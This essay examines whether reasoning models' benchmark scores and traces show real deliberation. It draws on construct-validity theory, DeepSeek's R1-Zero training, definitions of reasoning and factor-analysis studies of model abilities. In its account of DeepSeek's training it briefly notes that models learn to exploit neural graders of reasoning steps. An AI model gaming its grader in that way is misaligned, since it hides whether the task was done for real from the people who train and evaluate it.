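# Construct validity and the claim that reasoning models think

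## Why a high score does not show that a model thinks

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long intermediate text before it gives its answer. Researchers call this text a trace, or a chain of thought. The companies that sell the models call it thinking, and many of their products have a thinking mode, which produces a trace, and a non-thinking mode, which answers without one.

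Construct validity is a concept from psychological testing. It is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. Reasoning models now score very high on tests of mathematics, science and programming. Construct validity is at issue when people take these scores, together with the models' reasoning traces, as a sign that the models think.

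"Thinking" is too loose a word to test. Deliberation is a narrower property, which means working through intermediate steps that are about the problem and that determine the answer. A student can deliberate carefully and still get the answer wrong, or get it right without deliberating by remembering it from last year's paper.

### How a model comes to write a trace

Reasoning traces began as a prompting technique. In 2022 researchers found that language models made fewer mistakes on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt included examples of written-out reasoning, or just an instruction to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first model trained to do this without such a prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). All major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning,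 and Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that the largest advances have been in domains where answers are easy to verify.

The reason for that last point lies in the training method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero started as an ordinary language model and saw no human-written solutions during this stage. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. A program then gave each attempt a reward for a correct final answer (for code, one that passed a set of tests) and a reward for putting the text before the answer between the right tags. What counted was how an attempt did against the other 15:

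$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which determines how much the training update raises or lowers that attempt's probability. Suppose all 16 attempts have the right format and four reach the right answer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every attempt gets the same format reward, so it cancels out, and the mean of the remaining rewards is 0.25. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

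The advantage applies to the attempt as a whole. If a trace contains a mistake or a page of irrelevant text but still ends in the right number, the update makes everything in it more probable, including the mistake or irrelevant text. DeepSeek deliberately put no constraint on the content of the reasoning, partly because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back. They also avoided using a second neural network to grade the steps, because models tend to learn to exploit such graders.

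R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and phrases of self-correction appeared in them. In one trace, the model squares both sides of an equation, continues for a few lines, then stops to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation.

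Some details in the developers' own account call for caution about reading this as a machine catching itself in a mistake, which is roughly how they read it. They attribute the growth in what they call thinking time to "intrinsic adaptation", but they also report that length and accuracy both jumped when they raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The prompt template included the word "thinks" from the start, in an instruction about what the assistant does before it answers. For the released model, R1, the developers collected thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. They also added a reward for keeping to one language, which made traces more readable and performance slightly worse. So the trace of a released model may sound like a person thinking partly because people wanted it to.

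The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about this sort of naming in 1976, in a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes. He said that a programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has begged the question. He advised naming it G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

### Constructs, criteria and two ways to mismeasure

Measurement theory distinguishes criteria from constructs. A criterion is an outcome that researchers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook. A construct is a property that they can only infer from several indicators, such as mathematical ability or deliberation.

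Take a questionnaire for anxiety, with items on worry, sleep, a racing heart and so on. Three kinds of evidence bear on whether it measures anxiety:

- **Structural evidence** shows that the parts of a measure relate to one another as the theory of the construct says they should. If anxiety has a mental and a bodily side, answers about worry should go together, answers about bodily symptoms should go together, and people high on one side should tend to be high on the other.
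- **Convergent evidence** shows that different measures of the same construct agree. People with high scores on the questionnaire should also strike a clinician as anxious in an interview.
- **Discriminant evidence** shows that one can tell a measure of the construct apart from measures of other things. If the questionnaire ranks people in the same order as their daily coffee intake does, it may be a measure of caffeine.

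In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick described two general ways a measure can fail. In construct underrepresentation, the measure leaves out part of the construct, as an anxiety questionnaire would if it covered only bodily symptoms. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores vary with something other than the construct, such as people's readiness to admit to their feelings. Messick thought that every assessment suffers from both to some extent.

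Irrelevant variance can lower scores, as when poor readers fail a history test because of its long sentences, but it can also raise them. In one of Messick's examples, a musician taking a sight-reading test already knows the piece well, so the examiners mistake a practiced performance for sight-reading. Inflated scores are a persistent concern with language models because their training text may contain the test itself or thousands of problems like it.

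Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on the construct being measured. Messick pointed out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant to a test of a broader "mathematical power". Similarly, a good mathematician knows many standard results and techniques, so a test of mathematical competence can fairly reward remembering them. But if a correct answer is used as evidence that a model deliberated, a remembered solution is a rival explanation.

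Accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, can have both faults. It does not measure the process, because scorers look only at the answer, and several processes can produce the same answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with questions from well-known tests. One asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and nobody could derive that label without having seen it before. Another says that Sammy wanted to go to where the people were and offers "populated areas" as an option, so word association is enough to answer it. A third describes a special education programme that helped the children in a study, concludes that it would help all children, and asks for the flaw. The correct option is that many of the children in the study had previously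 received some other education.

Nwadike and colleagues hold that answering this last question requires a search through possible interpretations, which neither memory nor association can replace. But they judged this from reading the question and report no measurement of how models answer it. Logic exams often rely on overlooked background factors, so a model trained on hundreds of such questions could perhaps pick the right option by association too.

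Test makers do not usually establish that a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, 18.5% of which targeted reasoning. Most of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned something whose meaning is contested. The reviewers found evidence of construct validity in just 53.4% of the articles, even though they counted generously and could accept a remark that the design better captured what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because reviewers agreed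 only moderately when two of them coded the same article, and the sample ends in 2024, when reasoning models were new.

Bean and colleagues break each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, which helps to locate the gap between what a benchmark is meant to measure and what it scores. For GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer, which does not measure the steps.

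### From Olympiad problems to deliberation

A benchmark score that does not support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from the claim somebody wants to make and work back to the evidence it needs. They ask whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct, and whether it is about what was measured or something else. If it is about something else, they ask whether the measurement predicts that thing directly or only through a construct in between. The further the claim is from what was measured, the more evidence it needs.

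Their main example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They compare two claims that one might build on that result, and the claim that reasoning models think adds a further one on top:

1. The system solves Olympiad problems.
2. It can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook.
3. It has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning.
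4. It deliberates.

Solving Olympiad problems is a criterion, and the test measures it directly. The remaining questions are whether the test covers the range of Olympiad problems and whether the model would score similarly on next year's exam.

Textbook linear algebra is also a criterion, but a different one, so somebody has to show that Olympiad scores predict it. Salaudeen and colleagues find the inference reasonable because Olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques such as linear algebra. Their reason is doubtful, since school mathematics is in principle enough to solve the contest's problems. The doubt matters little, though, because anyone can give the system the textbook questions and count its correct answers. If Olympiad accuracy reliably predicts textbook accuracy, it is a valid predictor whether the system reasons or matches patterns, so nobody needs a theory of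 what happens inside the system.

Expert-level reasoning is a construct, so claiming that a model has it requires all three kinds of evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues call the inference much weaker, because human reasoning also includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking. However, they shift here from mathematical reasoning to reasoning in general, which makes the gap between the evidence and the claim look wider than it is for the claim they first state. They also examine GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as a measure of general reasoning. They find its structural validity unclear, its convergent validity unverified, and no way yet to distinguish scientific reasoning from specialised knowledge and memorisation. They add that AI research has no agreed nomological network, the psychological term for a map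 of how constructs relate to one another and to observable measures.

The claim that a model deliberates is about how it produces its answers. A high score supports this claim only to the extent that the score would be less likely without deliberation. If recall or association would have produced the same score, the score does not favour either explanation. Calling a model "expert-level", by contrast, may just mean that it produces what an expert would produce, and good results on more and harder tasks are the right evidence for that.

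People have been poor judges of which problems can be solved only by deliberation, which weakens the argument that some problems are too hard to solve any other way. Brute-force search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, even though, according to Quanta Magazine, it was hard in the 1990s to imagine how it could.

What the models can do is no longer seriously disputed. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* notes that systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in 2025. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines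 of Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs, and that independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof-checkers by the next day. No model could have simply recalled that proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, decline to call it a proof, but their reason is that it gives people no insight.

But a proof-checker, like the reward in training, evaluates only the final output. It accepts any valid proof, however it was produced, and in this case a mathematician contributed as well as a model.

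Researchers disagree about that process. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepts the results but disagrees with that description. His working hypothesis is that the model does "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the trace works like the words people mumble to jog their memory, which hardly matter as long as they bring back the right thing. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute considers it settled that traces improve accuracy, but adds that the text need not reflect what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed without loss.

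Bubeck finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than why they can do it. Mitchell replies that people can trust a system, including in fields where they cannot check its work, only if its right answers come from right reasons. Outsiders have limited means of finding out what reasons lie behind the strongest models' answers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, and OpenAI released only a rewritten summary with one celebrated proof in 2026. Much of the detailed evidence therefore comes from smaller models with public weights, and researchers on both sides grant that those findings may not apply to the strongest models.

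## What the claim of deliberation asserts

Before researchers can test whether a model deliberates, they have to define deliberation and say what would count as measuring it. Psychologists have three main accounts of what makes a measure valid, and each requires different evidence.

### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, address properties that have no fully satisfactory criterion. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. A psychologist might check a new test of rigidity against that rating, but the rating could easily be no better than the test.

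They recommended collecting many pieces of indirect evidence instead. In their main example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further results favour anxiety. The scores correlate at 0.45 with how tense the students' fraternity brothers think they are, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Patients with a diagnosed anxiety state have the highest average. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

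The stated relations between anxiety and these other things form a nomological network. "Nomological" comes from the Greek for "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*). On this account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network. To show that a model deliberates, researchers would state how deliberation relates to things such as the number of steps in a problem, the time people need to solve it and the recall of facts. They would then check whether their measurements fit those relations.

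A network can also give researchers reason to reject the observations it started from. Cronbach and Meehl's example is temperature, which people first judged by touch. Thermometers roughly agreed with touch but gave more regular results, and physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands. When touch and a thermometer disagree now, people trust the thermometer. The impression that a trace reads like somebody thinking may be a similar starting point, which researchers will give up once they have better measures.

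Messick, and later Michael Kane, were more interested in the conclusions people draw from scores. They held that validity depends on how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use. Suppose a hospital wants its doctors to check a model's diagnoses by reading the traces. It needs evidence that a trace is about the patient in question, that the steps in it led to the diagnosis, that both hold for other kinds of patient, and that doctors notice the mistakes when they read one. A software company that uses the same model but thoroughly tests every program the model writes may need none of this evidence.

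In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and a rise in it makes the mercury expand. A measure of deliberation meets them only if deliberation occurs in the model and more of it causes higher scores.

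### Reasoning as a place in a network

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. He objects to the causal account on the grounds that nobody knows what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble it. Studies of internal mechanisms might one day answer this, but he thinks they have mainly explained narrow things, such as how a model stores the location of Paris or adds two numbers. Defenders of the causal account could instead define an ability as the behaviour itself, but their account would then no longer be causal, since success on one kind of task does not cause success on another.

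Freiesleben objects that Messick's and Kane's account offers little help with saying what a construct is. People cannot argue from a score that a model reasons until they know what they mean by reasoning. Freiesleben points out that Kane himself thought conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network to support them.

For reasoning, Freiesleben does not build a network from scratch. He starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which many psychologists regard as the best supported theory of its kind. It has three levels:

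- **Narrow tasks**, such as continuing a number sequence, judging a syllogism or solving a planning problem.
- **Broad abilities**, each of which combines several tasks. Reasoning is one, and others include working memory, processing speed and long-term retrieval.
- **A general factor**, called *g*, which accounts for the tendency of people who are good at one of the broad abilities to be good at the others.

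Freiesleben wants researchers to settle on such a network before they write any questions. They would then build a benchmark for each narrow task and check that independently made benchmarks for the same task agree. A model's reasoning score would be a weighted average of its scores on the reasoning tasks, and researchers would compare it with the model's scores for other abilities. In people, reasoning correlates with working memory and is largely independent of emotional intelligence, so a reasoning benchmark for models should show the same pattern. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some models do very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. That does not fit the human network, but either the tests or the theory could be wrong.

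Freiesleben judges language models by a theory of human abilities because, he argues, people who hear that a model reasons well will understand the word as they would for a person and expect related abilities to come with it. He accepts that the right network for models may differ. But on his account, changing the network changes the meaning of the word, so a network that fits models better may do less to justify what people assume when they hear "reasoning".

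A network of abilities also leaves out most of what matters for deliberation. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes how well people do on various kinds of task and which kinds go together, but not how people reach their answers. A network for deliberation must include relations such as how changing one of the steps affects the answer. Cronbach and Meehl's account allows such relations. Their evidence for the anxiety test includes an experiment on the extent to which painful electric shocks impair people's thinking.

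According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with a network, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Freiesleben expects quantifying validity this way to be easier with language models. Researchers can easily run a model on one more benchmark, whereas it is hard to get the same volunteers to take dozens of tests.

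He offers this partly as an answer to Borsboom, who doubted that a network can pin down a construct. In Borsboom's view, few if any theoretical terms in psychology have a place in a network that nothing else could fill. More tests narrow the possibilities, but if all of them are written questions with one right answer, "has seen a lot of exam questions" might fit the results as well as "reasons well".

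Borsboom also wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that a real causal structure would produce systematic correlations, so finding them is at least a necessary condition, and that even without such a structure, correlations give people some justification for describing models in psychological terms. But a real causal structure need not produce correlations, because the effects of different causes can cancel out. Suppose a model writes more on harder problems and also gets more of them wrong. Each extra step might improve its chances of a correct answer, even though its longest traces would tend to end in wrong ones.

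The objection is especially serious for deliberation, which by definition involves the causal claim that the intermediate steps determine the answer. Correlations between benchmark scores cannot establish that. However, the causal evidence may be easier to get than Freiesleben's argument suggests. He treats reasoning as a hidden attribute that researchers would have to locate inside the model. But a trace is text, so anyone who runs an open model can change a line of it and see what happens to the answer, which nobody can do with a person's train of thought.

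On Messick's and Kane's account, a different shortcoming of a network is that it does not show which relations matter for a given purpose. Freiesleben grants that their approach will become useful once researchers are clearer about what the constructs mean. But what a construct should include may depend on its use from the start. The hospital needs the steps in the trace to be the ones that determined the diagnosis. A teacher who wants worked solutions for class only needs the steps to be correct, even if the model reached the answer another way.

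The accounts can be combined, as some of the psychologists Freiesleben cites have proposed. A network supplies predictions about deliberation. Borsboom's account is a reason to give the most weight to experiments that intervene on the steps, and Messick's and Kane's accounts are a reason to ask how someone wants to use the result.

### Definitions in use

In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% of the articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. Nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about four in ten articles had a widely accepted one. The figures cover every subject from code generation to harmlessness, so they do not show whether reasoning benchmarks are better or worse than the rest.

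Of the definitions, 61.2% described a combination of several abilities and 36.5% a single one. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring each ability separately when there are several. Where there is no consensus, they suggest that authors at least state what their definition excludes, for example that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning. That exclusion would help only if the scoring could detect memorised answers, but 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on an exact match with the right answer, and 40.7% relied on that alone.

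Names can take the place of definitions. McDermott's advice to prefer a neutral name like G0034 also applies to a "thinking mode". The Decoder's *Wait a minute! Researchers say AI's "chains of thought" are not signs* reports that the group led by Kambhampati, who favours the retrieval hypothesis, calls it "cargo cult" thinking to treat chain-of-thought text as human thought. The group uses the neutral term "intermediate tokens". A neutral name leaves open whether the system understands.

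#### Slow thinking

Psychologists often distinguish between two kinds of mental process. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on shortcuts. System 2 is slow, takes conscious effort and is usually more accurate. A natural definition of deliberation is System 2 thinking. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) applied the distinction to language models before reasoning models existed.

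One study used 150 mathematical puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one puzzle, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is how long it takes to fill half the cave. The tempting answer is 30 days and the right one is 59. People solved 38% of the puzzles. One of the later GPT-3 models solved 5% and gave the tempting answer to 80%, while ChatGPT-4 solved 96%.

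ChatGPT-4 usually wrote out its working, which looks like System 2. When told to give the shortest possible answer without explanation, its accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%, and that of ChatGPT-3.5 did not change significantly. Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that these models had well-developed intuitions from exposure to similar problems. In support of this, GPT-3 reached 92% on puzzles like the one about the bats after seeing seven solved examples.

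Deliberation is hard to define by the tasks that need it, because puzzles that force most people to slow down did not force these models to. The features of System 2, such as slowness, accuracy and conscious effort, do not help much either. A long trace takes time to produce even if it is padding. Accuracy is a result of the process, and there is no agreed way to test a model for conscious effort.

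Hagendorff and colleagues say they use words such as "deliberation" only for convenience, but they conclude that written-out reasoning serves as a System 2 process. They found that writing out steps can help. When they told GPT-3 to use algebra, its correct answers rose from 5% to 28%, and its tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%. Its other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%, because it often chose a bad strategy or carried it out badly.

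#### Search

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning by its structure, as a search that goes through a chain of intermediate states:

$$s_1 = f_1(x), \quad s_2 = f_2(s_1), \quad \dots, \quad s_k = f_k(s_{k-1})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $s_t$ is the state after step $t$, and $f_t$ is the operation that produces it. The search stops at the first state $s_k$ for which $H(x, s_k) = 1$, meaning that it has reached the goal. Deliberation requires both the choice of the next step and the number of steps to depend on what the search has found so far. For example, someone looking for lost keys decides where to look next based on where they have already looked, and stops on finding them. Following a recipe also takes several steps, but it doesn't meet this requirement because the steps are fixed in advance.

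The definition suggests why a trace might matter. A model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so it cannot compute for longer on a single token when a problem needs more steps. With a trace, it can write down a partial result and use it as input for later tokens. Nwadike and colleagues cite a proof that, under idealised conditions, this lets a model carry out any computation that a general-purpose computer could do in the same number of steps.

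But the mathematical limits on models without a trace apply to problems that can grow without bound. Any actual exam question has a fixed length, and a large network may have enough layers to answer it directly. The proof also shows only what a model could do with a trace, not whether real models use theirs this way.

Nwadike and colleagues add that the same problem can require reasoning from one model and not from another. A model that has seen three school mathematics questions of some kind may have to search for the answer to the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may be able to answer the next by completing a familiar pattern. So researchers cannot tell whether a question tests deliberation just by reading it. They also need to know what was in the training data, or use questions that could not have been in it.

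#### Exact rules

For Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, reasoning is a process of choosing rules and applying them to beliefs and evidence. Each step updates the beliefs:

$$B_{t+1} = r(B_t, E_{t+1}), \quad r \in R_t$$

$B_t$ stands for the beliefs at step $t$, $E_{t+1}$ for the evidence available at the next step, and $r$ for a rule from the current set $R_t$. The rules may change between steps, and a system can learn them from data. A step is valid if it comes from applying a rule exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". A valid step is sound if its premises are true. A statistician who correctly applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new data, reasons validly even if the initial estimate was badly wrong.

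A "reasoning zombie" is a system that produces reasoning-like output without a valid process behind it. A perfect zombie would behave like a reasoner in every circumstance, while an imperfect one must behave differently in at least some. Lawrence and Maasch consider perfect zombies purely theoretical. They believe that imperfect ones already exist, but do not try to settle whether today's reasoning models are among them. The idea is useful because researchers can look for differences in behavior where Lawrence and Maasch consider benchmarks least reliable, which is in unfamiliar conditions, rare events and adversarial attacks.

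Exact rule-following is both too broad and too narrow as a definition of deliberation. It includes a system that picks its rules at random, or one that keeps applying a rule that leaves its beliefs unchanged. Lawrence and Maasch accept both consequences because they treat the choice of rules as separate from validity. The definition is also too narrow because a student who slips in the middle of a long division is not validly reasoning at that step, though most people would say that the student is deliberating and has made a mistake. Lawrence and Maasch do say that their claims are not about human reasoning.

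It is also difficult to decide what the rules are. A neural network carries out its arithmetic to the precision of the computer, so if that arithmetic counts as the rule, everything the network does is valid. The definition excludes something only once somebody specifies the problem's own rules, such as those of algebra or logic. Lawrence and Maasch leave that choice to the researchers who study each kind of problem.

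*Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* defines reasoning more narrowly, as a process in which ideas clash and develop into a synthesis. That may be a good description of weighing a moral dilemma or revising a theory, but by that definition somebody who solves an equation without doubting the method would hardly count as reasoning.

### Whether models think at all

Philosophers have approached the matter through the broader notion of thinking. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, give an argument with two premises:

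1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.

One argument that ChatGPT does not think has two premises. The first is that anything that thinks is rational, meaning that most of its inferences are correct, so that the beliefs it starts from support the beliefs it ends up with. The reason given is that something which never responded correctly to its evidence would be better described as not thinking than as thinking extremely badly. The second premise is that ChatGPT is not rational. The reason given is that a model's initial beliefs, if it had any, would be about statistical patterns in words, and such beliefs do not support conclusions about the world.

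Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reject the first premise because a bad inference is still an inference. A mathematics teacher who marks a student's inference as incorrect does not conclude that the student made none. This example does not fully answer Stoljar and Zhang's argument, which concerns a thinker who never gets anything right, whereas the student presumably gets other things right. But Gottlieb and colleagues also examine several theories of inference and find that each allows for bad inferences. On one theory, to infer is to follow a rule built into the mind, and that rule could be a fallacy. For example, a creature might always infer "it rained" from "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "the ground is wet".

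However, they do not think that language models make inferences. They suggest that if the models think at all, they do so only by association. Suppose somebody eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and then vomits. The smell may make them feel sick from then on, even if they learn that their plate had been poisoned. Extinction or counterconditioning can change an association, but reasons cannot. In extinction, one thing keeps occurring without the other. In counterconditioning, it becomes linked to something with the opposite value, such as a punishment in place of a reward.

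This gives them a test. If extinction and counterconditioning are the only direct ways to change a transition between two thoughts, and giving reasons does not work, the transition is probably associative. They apply it to the ways in which people change what a model does:

- **Further training on text** is extinction. A model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously", and will gradually stop doing so if its developers go on to train it on the whole of Wikipedia.
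- **Training on human ratings** is counterconditioning, because a low rating discourages the response that received it.
- **Changing a setting**, such as how randomly the model picks its next word, does not act on any particular transition. They compare it to putting electrodes in somebody's brain.
- **Chatting** looks like giving reasons, for instance when a user tells the model that Baltimore is not in Texas. But the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same during a chat. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that any beliefs would be stored in the weights, so the model cannot come to believe what the user tells it or act on it as a reason.

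Most of the argument depends on the last point, and the assumption about beliefs is doubtful. A person multiplying two large numbers in their head holds each partial result for a few seconds and uses it without committing it to long-term memory. The text in a model's context could serve as the same kind of temporary store. Gottlieb and colleagues describe a prompt that pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, after which a model correctly pairs 4 with 9. They grant that this does not look much like associative learning. They do not discuss reasoning traces, in which a model writes down its own partial results and continues from them.

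The test also classifies a habit by how it changes. Children learn long division through practice, praise and correction, but what they learn is a procedure whose steps depend on one another. Reinforcement learning could produce such a procedure in a model, or it could produce a set of associations, and the training method alone does not show which.

Neither side's conclusion would settle whether reasoning models deliberate. Gottlieb and colleagues count it as thinking when the word "unscrupulous" brings lawyers to mind, but that association isn't deliberation. Researchers could also find, without deciding whether a model has beliefs, that its steps are about the problem and determine its answer. A version of Stoljar and Zhang's worry still applies, because deliberation requires the steps to be about the problem and not merely about the words in it. Researchers can test this by rewording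 a problem without changing its meaning, and by changing a crucial condition while keeping almost all the words.

### Six predictions

The definition of deliberation used here requires less than most others. The steps have to be about the problem and determine the answer, but they do not have to be conscious, free of mistakes or in plain English. If a model works this way, certain results should follow that rival explanations do not predict.

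Three main explanations compete with deliberation. In recall, the model retrieves a stored answer or worked solution. In surface matching, it responds to words and formats that usually go with a certain answer. In mere verbosity, it writes a long trace because training rewarded length, and the trace's content does not affect the answer.

No single prediction rules out all three. For example, a model that had memorised a worked solution would write steps that build on one another but would have trouble with a new problem. The predictions are also about what usually happens, since someone who deliberates can still be careless or get lucky.

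| Evidence | If models deliberate | If a rival explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of many models | Scores on tasks that need several steps go together, and are distinct from scores on tests of knowledge | Recall: scores on these tasks mostly follow knowledge and exposure to similar questions |
| Content of traces | Later steps use earlier results, and the model goes back mainly when something has gone wrong | Verbosity: phrases of doubt and checking appear whether or not there is a mistake |
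| Length of traces | Among problems of the same type, those that take people longer get longer traces | Verbosity: length depends on the topic, the format or the model's habits |
| New and altered problems | Accuracy holds up on new problems of equal difficulty. Changing a crucial condition changes the answer, and changing a name does not | Recall: accuracy drops on new problems. Surface matching: irrelevant changes in wording alter the answer, and crucial ones may not |
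| Edited traces | If somebody alters an intermediate result, the answer changes to match, unless the model notices and corrects it. Irrelevant text of the same length helps much less than the real trace | Recall: the answer stays the same. Verbosity: irrelevant text helps about as much |
| States inside the model | Intermediate results are present before the answer, and altering them changes the answer to match | Recall: the answer is present from the start and does not depend on intermediate results |

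## Structural evidence from benchmark scores: is there a separate reasoning ability?

If models deliberate, their scores on tasks with several steps should correlate more strongly with each other than with their scores on tests of knowledge. Researchers have looked for this pattern with factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed to study human intelligence. Most found one general factor behind scores on nearly all benchmarks, and little sign of a separate factor for reasoning.

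### How factor analysis works

A latent factor is an unobserved variable that researchers introduce to explain why a set of scores correlate. The latent factor model treats scores as loadings times factors, plus error:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ lists one language model's scores, and $f$ lists its level on each factor. The loadings in $L$ measure how strongly each test depends on each factor, and $e$ is the part of each score that is specific to that test, including chance.

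Take two tests and one factor, all with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

$$x_1 = 0.8f + e_1, \qquad x_2 = 0.7f + e_2$$

A language model that is one standard deviation above average on the factor will typically be 0.8 standard deviations above average on the first test and 0.7 on the second. If the errors are unrelated, the factor is the only link between the tests, so they correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. In practice, researchers start with the correlations among many tests and look for loadings that would reproduce them.

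Now suppose there are two factors, reasoning and knowledge, which correlate at 0.5. Two reasoning tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 still correlate at 0.56. But a reasoning test with a loading of 0.8 and a knowledge test with a loading of 0.7 correlate at only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28. A gap like this would support a separate reasoning ability. If the two factors correlated at nearly 1, the gap would disappear and a single factor would explain the scores just as well.

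In an exploratory analysis, any test can load on any factor, and researchers name each factor afterwards by looking at which tests load highly on it. In a confirmatory analysis, they decide beforehand which tests belong to which factor and set the other loadings to zero, so they can find that their grouping fits the data poorly. A confirmatory analysis would be good evidence for a reasoning factor if including that factor explained the correlations better than a single factor did, and if the same result held for other models and other tests.

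### One factor or several

An early study by Burnell and colleagues (2023) found a reasoning factor in an exploratory analysis of 29 models released between 2021 and early 2023. Ryan Kearns reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that they found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Reasoning and comprehension correlated at 0.51, so they were fairly distinct.

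However, the reasoning factor included a test of social bias as well as mathematics problems, and some tests of deductive reasoning fell under the comprehension factor instead. The study had only about as many models as tasks, too few to estimate the correlations precisely. The three factors also reproduced the correlations poorly, scoring 0.70 on a fit index for which psychologists usually want at least 0.90.

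Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tried a confirmatory analysis. In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, then removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They assembled 12 tests and assigned three to each of four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory: fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular fields.

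The four-factor model failed because it gave two of the factors negative unexplained variance, which is impossible. After exploring the data, Ilić and Gignac settled on a model with a general factor behind all 12 tests, a weaker factor behind the tests of reading and knowledge, and no separate factor for reasoning. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in studies of people.

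The choice of tests may partly explain this result. One of the three tests of fluid reasoning, HellaSwag, asks for the most plausible continuation of a description, such as one of a woman trying to wash a dog that keeps running away. HellaSwag scores correlated at 0.95 with scores on a reading test, but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with scores on the other two reasoning tests. Ilić and Gignac also used questions from a single set of elementary mathematics problems to measure both reasoning and quantitative knowledge. A model could have a distinct reasoning ability that these tests would not detect.

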